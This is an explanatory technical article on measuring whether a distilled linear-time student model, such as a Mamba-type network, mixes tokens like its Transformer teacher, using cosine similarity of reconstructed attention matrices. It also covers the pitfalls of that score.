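# Cosine similarity of attention matrices as a test of whether a distilled student computes like its Transformer teacher

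## Attention, linear-time layers and distillation

The cosine similarity of attention matrices measures how similarly two language models combine the words of a text. An attention matrix is a table of weights that records, for every position in the text, how much the model draws on each other position. Researchers use the score mainly to test whether a student model, trained to copy a teacher model, has learned the teacher's inner workings as well as its answers. The teacher is usually a Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The student may have a different design that handles long text with less computation but has no ordinary attention matrix, in which case researchers have to reconstruct an equivalent matrix before comparing the two models.

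### Softmax attention

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token as a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, in which an attention step moves information between positions and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Within a layer, one token can therefore influence another only through attention.

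The attention step multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score for how relevant j is to i. Vaswani and colleagues divide that score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, because raw dot products grow with d_k and would make the weights too extreme for training to go well. A softmax then exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each by their total. The output at i is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

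Y = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

and the softmax term is the attention matrix. Models that generate text one token at a time also need a causal mask, since a position must not draw on tokens that come after it. The mask sets the scores of later positions to −∞, and the softmax turns those into weights of zero.

Here is an invented attention matrix for a three-token text:

| | Mary | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
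| **Mary** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **lost** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **her** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

"Mary" comes first and can attend only to itself, so its row holds a single 1. The output at "lost" is 73% the value vector of "Mary" and 27% its own. For "her", suppose the scores are 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the last row. Two thirds of the output at "her" comes from "Mary", which is desirable because the pronoun refers to her. The softmax ensures that no entry is negative and that every row adds up to 1. Layers without a softmax need not have these properties.

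A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with its own learned projections, and combined their outputs with another learned matrix. Each head produces its own attention matrix for each text. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for one sentence.

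The attention matrix has one entry for each pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the attention computation. During generation, the model also keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token.

### Linear attention and state-space models

The softmax is the obstacle to anything cheaper. The exponential of a query-key product does not split into a part that depends only on the query and a part that depends only on the key, so the model has to compare each new query with every stored key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product φ(q)ᵀφ(k) that does split. Here φ is a feature map, a function that turns one vector into another. They chose elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive x and eˣ for negative x, so that all weights stay positive.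 Once the product splits, the order of multiplication is free:

(φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ) V = φ(Q) (φ(K)ᵀV)

The left side builds the full table of position pairs and the right side never does. With a causal mask, the right side turns into two running totals:

S_i = S_(i-1) + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ and z_i = z_(i-1) + φ(k_i)

The output at position i is φ(q_i)ᵀS_i divided by φ(q_i)ᵀz_i. Each new token takes the same amount of work regardless of how much text precedes it. The method is called linear attention because total time therefore grows in proportion to length.

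Replacing softmax attention with linear attention changes what the layer can compute. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso et al., 2024) shows that a feature map that reproduces the softmax's exponential exactly has infinitely many entries, so an exact recurrent version would need infinite memory. Any real linear-attention layer uses a finite feature map, which can't reproduce the exponential exactly. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang et al., 2026) notes that softmax can put nearly all its weight on one token, and that many simple feature maps typically lose this ability. Its method learns the feature map from the teacher instead of fixing it in advance.

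State-space models reach linear time from another direction, a tradition of describing systems by a hidden state that evolves over time. In the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, such a layer computes, with C_t written as a row,

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the output, and the state h_t is a vector of N numbers. A_t determines how much of the old state carries over, B_t how the new token enters it, and C_t how the layer reads the output from it. In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, these quantities depend on the current token, so the layer can retain some tokens and pass over others. Mamba-2 simplifies A_t to a single number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole state. If that number is always 1, nothing fades, and the recurrence becomes linear attention without the final division. B_t then plays the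 part of the key, C_t of the query and x_t of the value.

In the smallest case, the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1. For the inputs 4, 2 and 6, the state is 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8. Each step uses the same arithmetic and overwrites the same memory, so time grows linearly with length while memory stays constant.

Linear layers save a lot of memory at long context lengths. In the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 30 of the 40 layers are linear. According to *HYPIC* (2026), each of these holds a fixed 1 MiB of state per request, while each full-attention layer needs 256 MiB of cache at a context of 128,000 tokens. On short texts, linear layers can use more memory than full attention. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the fixed state is larger than the cache below about 768 tokens, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention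 LLMs* (2026).

A fixed-size state cannot hold everything, though. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's cloud division, calls the KV cache "eidetic" memory, because it retains every past token exactly, and the recurrent state "fading" memory. Many current models, known as hybrids, therefore combine the two. Kimi K3, for instance, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. The SGLang project, which develops software for running language models, calculates that this cuts the cache from 105 KB to 27 KB per token.

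### The mixing matrix

For all their differences, these layers have a common mathematical form. Each can be written as

Y = MX

where X holds the inputs to the mixing step, one row per position, Y holds the outputs, and M is a square table with one row and one column per position. M is the mixing matrix. For softmax attention it is the attention matrix, and the value vectors take the place of X. A state-space layer has one too. In the one-number example above, the third output is 8, which equals 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6, so the third row of M is 0.25, 0.5, 1. Those weights add up to 1.75. Other choices of B and C would make some of them negative, so they cannot in general be read as shares of a whole, as softmax weights can.

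Sieber and colleagues point out that the state-space matrix M has the same dimensions as the attention matrix, which makes it possible to compare the two entry by entry. Attention weights are an intermediate result of the computation that defines a Transformer layer, whereas a state-space layer in its recurrent form produces its output without forming M. Dao and Gu describe the recurrence as a linear-time algorithm for a multiplication that would take quadratic time if one wrote out M and multiplied directly. Researchers who want M from a model such as Mamba have to reconstruct it from the recurrence.

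### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its standard form. A model that chooses among possible answers ends with a raw score z_i for each, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For distillation, one first divides the scores by a temperature τ:

q_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

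A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, giving unlikely answers more probability. The student learns to match these softened probabilities, which contain more information than the correct answer alone. In the paper's example, an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and a student can learn from that difference. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made 74.

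Hinton and colleagues defined the knowledge in a model as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of parameters. By that definition, a student that produces the same outputs through different computations has learned everything the teacher knows. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) criticize this approach because the usual training objective treats the teacher's internal computations as a black box.

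Most distillation aims to produce a smaller model, but conversion into a linear-time student replaces attention layers and leaves the size roughly unchanged. One reason to convert a model is to make inference faster and reduce its memory use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers of Qwen3-32B, roughly halved its memory use, and generated text up to 2.3 times as fast at a context of 128,000 tokens. The other reason is that conversion reuses a trained teacher, so it needs much less training than building a model from scratch. Pretraining Qwen3-8B took 36 trillion tokens, and the converted 8B models needed fewer than 150 billion more, under half a percent of that. The GPU time required varies a good deal between methods. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) cites 454 hours for LoLCATs and 18,328 for the hybrid Jet-Nemotron-2B.

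A student with no attention layers can predict text almost as well as its Transformer teacher. Moudgil and colleagues converted Pythia-1B into a Mamba-type model that reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The student still did worse on tasks that require recalling something from earlier in the text, as one would expect of a model with a fixed-size memory.

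Unlike the standard recipe, many conversion methods train on internal quantities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues first train each new layer to match the behaviour of the attention layer it replaces. In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) present MOHAWK, which begins by training the student's mixing matrices to match the teacher's. In a student trained that way, similar matrices are partly a product of the training objective, so a high score is less informative than it would be in a student trained only on the teacher's outputs.

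### Three meanings of "fidelity"

Calling a student faithful to its teacher may mean that its outputs are similar, that its internal quantities look similar, or that it produces its outputs through similar steps. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

**Output fidelity** is agreement between the two models' predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure it by how often student and teacher give the same top answer, and by the divergence between their full probability distributions. They separate it from accuracy because the two can move in opposite directions. When they distilled an image classifier into an identical network, additional training images raised the student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy on the test set. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*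 (2025) reports only a weak correlation between student performance and agreement with the teacher in language models.

Two models can also agree without one copying the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, because both are usually right. Their control is a second student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. If this second student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement is no evidence of what the first student learned from that teacher. A similarity score for internal quantities needs the same kind of control.

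**Internal resemblance** means that quantities inside the two models are similar on the same inputs. Attention-matrix similarity measures this, as do scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. In an experiment with networks trained on handwritten digits, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) found models that were statistically indistinguishable by CKA but differed significantly in what their individual neurons responded to and how their weights connected them. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that any similarity score computed from activations also depends on the inputs used.

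**Mechanistic fidelity** means that the same internal steps cause the outputs in both models. To test it, researchers have to change something inside each model and see how the answer changes. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, did this on a recall task with small models trained from scratch, without distillation. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3, the value that followed C earlier. At the largest size tested, the Transformer gave the right answer a probability of 100% and Mamba 90%. The researchers then corrupted the earlier C, which destroyed performance in both models, and restored the original activation at a single position in the input to the second layer. Restoring it at the value, the 3, brought the Transformer back to 100% but left Mamba at about 5%. Restoring it at the final C did the reverse.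 The two models were close in accuracy but had moved the information along different routes.

Output fidelity may be enough for somebody who only wants a cheaper model with good answers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network arrives at its answers, also need to know whether the student computes like its teacher, because most of their detailed findings concern Transformers. Suppose a team has traced a teacher's behaviour to a few attention heads and knows on which inputs those heads fail. If the team's company then deploys a linear-time student, these findings apply to it only if it works in the same way. There is reason to doubt this even when both models are Transformers. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) found that students reorganize, compress and sometimes drop parts of the teacher's machinery, and often rely more heavily on fewer components. *What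 Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) describes a student that still writes fluent text after losing one of the teacher's best-documented mechanisms.

Establishing mechanistic fidelity would be valuable because researchers could study whichever model is easier to study and apply the results to the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for when this is legitimate. The test uses interventions to find the components that do not matter for a task, alters them to create variants of each model, and checks whether internal similarity can distinguish one model's variants from the other model. Similarity is useful here, but only after interventions have identified which components matter. Sun and Toneva applied the test to sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to",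 where the right continuation is "Mary". Models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families matched well, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 out of 1. The average between families was 0.13, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two. On this task, an explanation worked out on a small Pythia model would have held for a large one but not for GPT-2.

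## How the similarity is computed, layer by layer

To compare a state-space student with its teacher, researchers recover the student's matrices from the recurrence, pair them with the teacher's, and compute a cosine for each pair. The procedure requires considerable judgement, so two careful teams could report noticeably different similarities for the same student and teacher.

### Recovering the student's matrix

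Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, recovered the matrix by unrolling the state-space recurrence, h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t with y_t = C_t h_t. Unrolling means substituting each state into the next until only the inputs are left. If the state starts at zero, the first three outputs are

y_1 = C_1 B_1 x_1

y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2

y_3 = C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 B_3 x_3

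The factor in front of x_j in the formula for y_i is entry (i, j) of the matrix:

M_ij = C_i (A_i A_(i-1) ⋯ A_(j+1)) B_j for j ≤ i

Entries with j > i are zero because the output at position i doesn't depend on later inputs. On the diagonal there are no A's to multiply, so the entry is C_i B_i. The result is the implicit attention matrix.

C_i and B_j correspond to a query and a key, but the product of A's between them has no counterpart in softmax attention, where the raw score for two tokens depends only on the query and key. In Mamba, a single token that triggers strong forgetting lowers the weight of every earlier token at all later positions.

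Mamba treats each entry of the token vectors as a separate sequence, called a channel, and gives each channel its own state of N numbers. These numbers evolve independently, so M_ij is a sum of N products of the kind above. The extracted matrix must use the values that enter the recurrence, which Mamba derives from a step size Δ_k computed for each token. A_k is exp(Δ_k A), where A is a learned negative number, and the factor on the input is Δ_k B_k. A larger step therefore erases more of the old state and writes more of the new token. Ali and colleagues also give a simplified matrix, which replaces the smooth function used to compute Δ_k with one that is zero for negative inputs. The simplified matrix is easier to interpret, but a similarity score should use the exact one.

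Mamba computes A, B and C from the tokens, so the matrix is different for every text. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, point out that most earlier state-space models used one fixed matrix for all inputs, and do not count such models as attention.

For a text of 1,024 tokens, M has about a million entries per head or channel. To avoid comparing matrices this large, *Attention Bridge* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the components used to compute them. A small trained network maps the student's B and C at each token onto the teacher's keys and queries. This does not measure attention-matrix similarity, and a good match between the components does not guarantee a good match between the full matrices.

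In Mamba-2 the matrix takes a simpler form. Each A_k is a single number a_k, so it can move to the front of the product, and the whole matrix becomes

M = D ∘ (C Bᵀ), with D_ij = a_i a_(i-1) ⋯ a_(j+1) for j ≤ i and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry. C Bᵀ holds a dot product for every pair of positions, like the raw scores in attention, and D is a mask whose values usually shrink with distance from the diagonal. All channels in a head, typically 64 or 128 according to Dao and Gu, have the same matrix. The diagonal of Dao and Gu's mask is 1 because a token's contribution has not yet decayed at its own position. Bick and colleagues print a version with a decay factor on the diagonal, so it is worth checking which convention the code follows.

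For linear attention, where every a_k is 1, including the final division gives the normalised form

M_ij = φ(q_i)ᵀφ(k_j) / Σ_(l≤i) φ(q_i)ᵀφ(k_l)

whose rows add up to 1, as softmax rows do. Moudgil and colleagues obtain the denominator cheaply by appending a column of ones to the values. Whatever the layer outputs for that column is the row sum. Their student acquires Mamba's decay in a later stage of training, and because the ones pass through the same recurrence, numerator and denominator then both contain the factor D.

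### Convolution, gate and normalisation

A Mamba layer has other steps before and after its recurrence. First, a short convolution replaces each token's value with a weighted sum of that value and those of the tokens just before it. The convolution spans four tokens in the models that Wang and colleagues used. The layer then applies an activation function called SiLU and runs the recurrence. Afterwards, it multiplies the output at each position by a gate, a number computed from the token at that position. Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step after the gate.

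The matrix that Ali and colleagues extract covers only the recurrence. The convolution is the most important omission because, as Moudgil and colleagues note, it also moves information between tokens. A student could draw on the preceding token entirely through its convolution, and the extracted matrix would not show this.

The later formulation by Wolf and colleagues writes the missing parts as matrices too and multiplies them together. With letters chosen to fit the notation here, it is

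H = G M Z F

and the factors apply from right to left:

- F is the convolution. Row i contains the filter weights at position i and the few positions before it.
- Z is the activation. SiLU(x) equals x times sigmoid(x), so the activation amounts to multiplying each value by its own sigmoid. Z has these sigmoids on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- M is the matrix from the recurrence.
- G has the gate values on its diagonal.

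Mamba-2 has one more diagonal matrix in front, for the normalisation. Wolf and colleagues leave out the layer's first and last linear projections because these work on each token separately, just as a Transformer's attention matrix excludes its feed-forward network.

Z and G contain numbers computed from the input text, so H reproduces what the layer did with that text. It cannot be used to predict what the layer would do if a word changed, because those numbers would change too. The same is true of a softmax attention matrix. In Mamba-2, the gate and the convolution differ from channel to channel, so including them means that a head no longer has one matrix for all its channels.

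The approach extends to other linear-time designs, including Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN. RWKV's weights already contain a softmax-like division, and only the gate applied afterwards changes the row sums. The RWKV version is slightly incomplete because Wolf and colleagues ignore a step that blends each token's value with the previous token's.

They found that the fuller matrix explained model outputs better than the basic one, for both images and text. That is a good reason to prefer H for identifying which tokens influenced an answer, but the case for using it to compare a student with its teacher is less clear. The convolution belongs in the comparison because a Transformer mixes tokens only through attention. The gate only rescales what arrives at a position, and the teacher's attention matrix contains nothing similar, so a student that mixes tokens exactly like its teacher could score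 lower because of its gate. Reporting the score with and without the gate would show how much the gate affects it.

The design of some students largely avoids this problem. Before matching matrices, Bick and colleagues set the convolution to the identity, so it passes every token through unchanged. They also set the gate to a constant 1 for the next stage and remove the activation after the convolution and the normalisation before the output. M then describes all the mixing in the student. Moudgil and colleagues also start with a neutral convolution and gate, but they train both in their second stage, so M describes their student completely at the start of that stage and only partly at the end.

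### Pairing heads, channels and directions

DeiT-Tiny and Vision-Mamba-Tiny both classify images by cutting them into patches and treating the patches as tokens. DeiT-Tiny, a small Transformer, has 3 heads per layer. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a Mamba model, has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, so there are 128 student matrices for every teacher matrix. Each channel's matrix is the sum of N inner matrices, with N = 16 in this model. Counting these inner matrices instead gives 2,048 for every teacher matrix.

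The architecture doesn't assign channels to heads, so the simplest approach is to average over each. Ali and colleagues average all the channels in a layer to explain Vision Mamba's decisions, and one can average the teacher's heads in the same way and compare the two means. Averaging loses some information. Mamba's entries can be negative, so if one channel gives a token a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the mean is zero although both channels used the token. Every channel also counts equally, however little it contributes to the layer's output.

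The explanation method's averaging code also adds an identity matrix to each layer's mean, to account for the connection that carries every token past the layer unchanged. This is reasonable for tracing influence through a network, but reusing the code for a similarity score adds ones to the diagonals of both the teacher's and the student's matrices, which usually raises the score.

Averaging is unnecessary if the student is designed with the comparison in mind. The heads of a standard Mamba-2 layer share B and C and differ in their decay. Bick and colleagues gave each head its own B and C, so they could train one student head for each teacher head. Because training sets the pairing, it needs no separate justification.

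Another option is to search the student for the best match to each teacher head. For particular heads in GPT-2, Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for the most similar counterpart in the six-layer DistilGPT-2, scoring attention patterns by CKA and by Pearson correlation. They considered the 20 student components with the largest direct effect on the answer, chose matches on 500 prompts and checked them on another 500. The second set protects against matches that scored well on the first only by luck. But the best of 20 candidates will still score higher than a typical one, so a fair baseline would run the same search on an unrelated model.

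Haskins and Adams matched heads by role. They inferred each important head's role from its attention pattern, tested it by restoring activations in corrupted inputs, and then looked for a student head with the same role. An advantage of this method is that it can show that a teacher head has no counterpart in the student, whereas a search for the highest similarity always returns a head. They found no counterpart for a head near the start of GPT-2 that attends to earlier mentions of a repeated element. But matching by role takes much more work and requires knowing the roles in advance.

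Each Vision Mamba layer scans the image patches once forwards and once backwards, which complicates the comparison. The forward scan gives a matrix with zeros above the diagonal and the backward scan gives one with zeros below it, while the image Transformer's attention matrix is full. Ali and colleagues add the two matrices for each channel. The sum covers all pairs of patches, but both scans contribute to each diagonal entry and only one contributes to every other entry. Wang and colleagues, who compare B and C with the teacher's keys and queries, instead compute a separate loss for each direction and add the losses.

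Both matrices must also list the same tokens in the same order. Image classifiers usually have an extra token that collects information for the final decision. Vision Mamba models can place it in the middle of the sequence rather than at the start, in which case the rows and columns of one matrix have to be reordered to match the other. Language models need a shared tokenizer, because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens and so produce matrices of different sizes.

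### Pairing layers

If teacher and student have the same number of layers and the student replaces the teacher's attention layers one by one, the pairing is obvious. Otherwise the usual choice is to match layers by relative depth. Wang and colleagues use the rule

g(l) = ⌊l T / L⌋

where l is a student layer, L the number of student layers, T the number of teacher layers, and the brackets mean rounding down. Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 24 layers and DeiT-Tiny 12, so g(l) is half of l, rounded down, and two neighbouring student layers share each teacher layer. The rule works if one numbers the layers of both models from 0. Wang and colleagues number student layers from 1, and then it assigns layer 1 to a teacher layer 0. If the teacher's numbering also starts at 1, there is no such layer. If it starts at 0, student layer 24 has no partner instead.

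Faumi and Sumanathilaka use a slightly different rule for DistilGPT-2, matching student layer d to teacher layer ⌊11d / 5⌋, with both models' layers numbered from 0. This pairs the student's last layer, 5, with the teacher's last, 11, whereas Wang and colleagues' rule would pair it with layer 10 and never use layer 11. The formula gives teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. The pairs listed beside it in the paper have 7 and 9 instead of 6 and 8, as rounding to the nearest whole number would give, but a table elsewhere in the paper has 6 and 8. It is therefore unclear which comparisons produced the reported similarities for those two student layers.

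Same-index pairing compares layer 0 with layer 0, layer 1 with layer 1, and so on. If the models differ in depth, it compares the last layer of the shorter one with a middle layer of the longer one. In Faumi and Sumanathilaka's data, switching from same-index to proportional pairing raised the mean similarity from 0.631 to 0.894, with no change to either model. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer, so one could also pair each student layer with the teacher layer it was copied from.

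Best-match pairing matches each student layer with the teacher layer that gives the highest score. It can reveal that a function has moved to a different depth, but its score can never be lower than a fixed rule's, so the same caution applies as for heads. When Wang and colleagues used different rules for training, even random pairs lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. We can infer little from this about measurement, where the rule determines which two matrices are compared.

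### The cosine

Let P be the teacher's matrix and M the student's. The flattened cosine treats each matrix as one long list of numbers:

cos(P, M) = Σ_ij P_ij M_ij / ( √(Σ_ij P_ij²) · √(Σ_ij M_ij²) )

The row-by-row version computes a cosine for each position i and then takes the mean over all n positions:

r_i = Σ_j P_ij M_ij / ( √(Σ_j P_ij²) · √(Σ_j M_ij²) )

mean row cosine = (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

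The flattened cosine and the row cosines both equal 1 if the matrices are identical. Multiplying the whole student matrix by a positive number changes neither. Multiplying each row by a different positive number can change the flattened cosine but not the row cosines. The row cosines therefore do not depend on whether a student's rows add up to 1, or on the gate, except that a negative gate value reverses the sign of its row.

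A three-token example shows how far the two versions can diverge. The teacher is a softmax head. The student is the one-number state-space layer introduced earlier, with B = C = 1 and a decay of 0.5:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| **Token 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Token 2** | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1, 0 |
| **Token 3** | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

To compute the flattened cosine, we multiply matching entries and add the products. The first row gives 1, the second 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and the third 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.75, for a total of 2.5. The squared entries add up to 1.94 for the teacher and 3.5625 for the student. The cosine is 2.5 / √(1.94 × 3.5625), or about 0.951.

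The row cosines are 1, 0.949 and 0.987, and their mean is about 0.979. The flattened score is lower because it also compares the sizes of the rows. If p_i and m_i are the lengths of row i in the two matrices (the square roots of the sums of squares), one can rearrange the formula into

cos(P, M) = [ Σ_i p_i m_i r_i / Σ_i p_i m_i ] × [ Σ_i p_i m_i / √(Σ_i p_i² · Σ_i m_i²) ]

The first bracket is an average of the row cosines, with longer rows weighted more heavily. The second is the cosine between the two lists of row lengths. The teacher's rows have lengths 1, 0.71 and 0.66, because softmax spreads a fixed total over more tokens as the text goes on. The student's rows have lengths 1, 1.12 and 1.15. The brackets come to 0.980 and 0.970, and their product is 0.951. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from the difference in row lengths rather than from which tokens the student favours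 within a row.

Some of the choices discussed above change the result by more than that:

| Change to the example | Flattened cosine | Mean row cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.979 |
| Rescale the student's rows to add up to 1 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Put the decay factor on the diagonal as well | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Add a convolution, half current token and half previous one | 0.834 | 0.930 |
| Add the identity matrix to both models | 0.989 | 0.997 |

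A student with the filter in the convolution row draws less on the current token than its recurrence suggests, but the basic extraction would still give 0.951.

Instead of a cosine, Bick and colleagues use the Frobenius distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. In the example, this distance is 0.709 and falls to 0.259 once the student's rows add up to 1, because unlike the cosine it depends on the overall size of the entries. Converting a published distance into a cosine requires the lengths of both matrices. Moudgil and colleagues do use a cosine, as the loss in a training stage that they describe as aligning attention weights, but it compares the layers' output vectors, which can be similar even when the attention matrices differ.

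### Choices to report

Masked entries, the zeros above the diagonal, do not affect either cosine because they add nothing to the products or the squares. They do affect measures that first subtract the mean, such as the Pearson correlation, which in the example is 0.896 with the masked zeros and 0.761 without them. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row cosine is 1 for any positive weight. Excluding this row lowers the mean row cosine in the example to 0.968, but the effect is negligible in a text of several hundred tokens. If shorter texts are padded to a common length, the calculation should exclude the rows and columns for the padding.

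The order of averaging matters more. Suppose a teacher has one head that attends only to the previous token and another that attends only to the current one, and the student has the same two heads in the opposite order. Averaging the heads first gives identical matrices and a cosine of 1, whereas comparing heads with the same number and then averaging gives 0 for every token that has a predecessor. *Enhancing Knowledge Distillation for LLMs with Response-Priming Prompting* (2024) computes a cosine for each head and then takes the mean, although it compares consecutive layers of a single model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compute the cosine separately for each head and each text. Averaging matrices over many texts beforehand would leave mainly the patterns that depend on position and weaken those that depend on the words.

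To interpret a published score, readers need to know which order the researchers used. Wang and colleagues plot the cosine similarity between each layer of Vision Mamba and an image Transformer, but do not state how they pooled channels, heads and directions.

The report should also include the input data and the length of the texts. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used 1,000 passages of 64 to 256 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, so their score describes the two models on that kind of text. A student might match its teacher closely over 200 tokens of plain narrative but diverge from it in a long technical document, where a fixed-size state has much more to retain.

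Finally, the score depends on which inputs the student's layers receive. In the matrix-matching stage of Bick and colleagues, each student layer receives the output of the teacher's preceding layer, and the components before the mixing step also match the teacher's. Any difference between the matrices must then come from that one layer, and researchers can compare all layers in parallel. In ordinary use, each student layer receives the output of the student's own earlier layers, and small errors can build up with depth. A score computed with the teacher's activations measures how well each layer can imitate its counterpart without errors from earlier layers, while a score computed with the student's own activations measures how similar the two complete models are when they run. A large gap between the two scores would point to accumulated error rather than to a layer that cannot form the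 right matrix.

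## What a cosine value can and cannot tell

Even after a team has settled these choices, attention heads that agree on very little can have a cosine of 0.95. A score that high between a student and its teacher therefore does not show that the two models combine tokens in almost the same way. A low score is also inconclusive, because heads with exactly the same output can score 0.

### Distance, scale and sign

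Dividing each matrix by its own length (its Frobenius norm) leaves the cosine unchanged and gives both matrices a length of 1. The squared distance between them is then

‖P − M‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖M‖² − 2 Σ_ij P_ij M_ij = 2(1 − cos)

When two matrices are scaled to unit norm and their cosine is 0.95, the distance between them is √0.1, or about 0.32, so their difference is nearly a third as large as either matrix. At a cosine of 0.99, the distance is still about 0.14. Small differences between high cosines therefore deserve more attention than they usually get.

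Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall scale of the matrices. This matters little when comparing two softmax heads, whose rows all add up to 1, but more when the student is a state-space model. If the student's matrix is exactly twice the teacher's, the cosine is 1, but the student's output is twice as large given the same value vectors. A later projection can undo a constant factor of two, but not a factor that changes from one text to the next.

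Cosine similarity can also mislead when the student's matrix has negative entries. A teacher row of (0.8, 0.2) and a student row of (0.8, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.88, even though the teacher adds some of the second token and the student subtracts the same amount. Conversely, reversing the sign of a student's whole matrix and of all its values leaves its output unchanged but turns a cosine of 0.95 into −0.95. Two softmax matrices always score between 0 and 1, so a negative score can only occur with a student whose weights can be negative.

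### Why unrelated attention matrices can look alike

Two long lists of random numbers centred on zero usually have a cosine near 0, because their positive and negative products cancel. Softmax weights are never negative, so nothing cancels. For two long rows whose weights vary independently of each other, the cosine is roughly

1 / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the weights in a row divided by their mean, assumed to be the same for both rows. With c = 0.1, which describes nearly uniform attention, the cosine is 0.99. With c = 1 it is 0.5, and with c = 3 it is 0.1. The rows are equally unrelated in all three cases.

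Sharp attention is much harder to match than diffuse attention. If one row puts all its weight on one of n tokens and another spreads its weight evenly, their dot product is 1/n and their lengths are 1 and 1/√n, so their cosine is 1/√n. For an image Transformer with 197 tokens (196 patches and one extra token for classification), that is about 0.07. The average cosine over many heads can therefore be high because most of the teacher's heads are diffuse, even if the student fails to match the few sharp ones.

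The causal mask makes diffuse heads look even more alike, because early rows cover only a few tokens and carry more weight in the cosine of the flattened matrices. For two nearly uniform heads and a 64-token text, the first row contributes 21% of the score, and the first ten rows together contribute 62%.

Attention sinks are another shared pattern. A sink is a position, often the first token, that receives much of the attention whatever the text is about. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) maps attention in GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models and shows the first token dominating from about the second or third layer onwards. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a model whose first token received 65% of the attention. Suppose two heads each put 65% on the first token and divide the rest equally among ten others, with no overlap between the two sets. Their cosine is 0.97,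 although the first token is the only one that both heads attend to.

Many heads also attend mainly to nearby tokens. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention matrices over many texts, using BERT and two similar models. In one of these, RoBERTa, about 90% of the averaged matrices had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start of a text or the boundaries within it.

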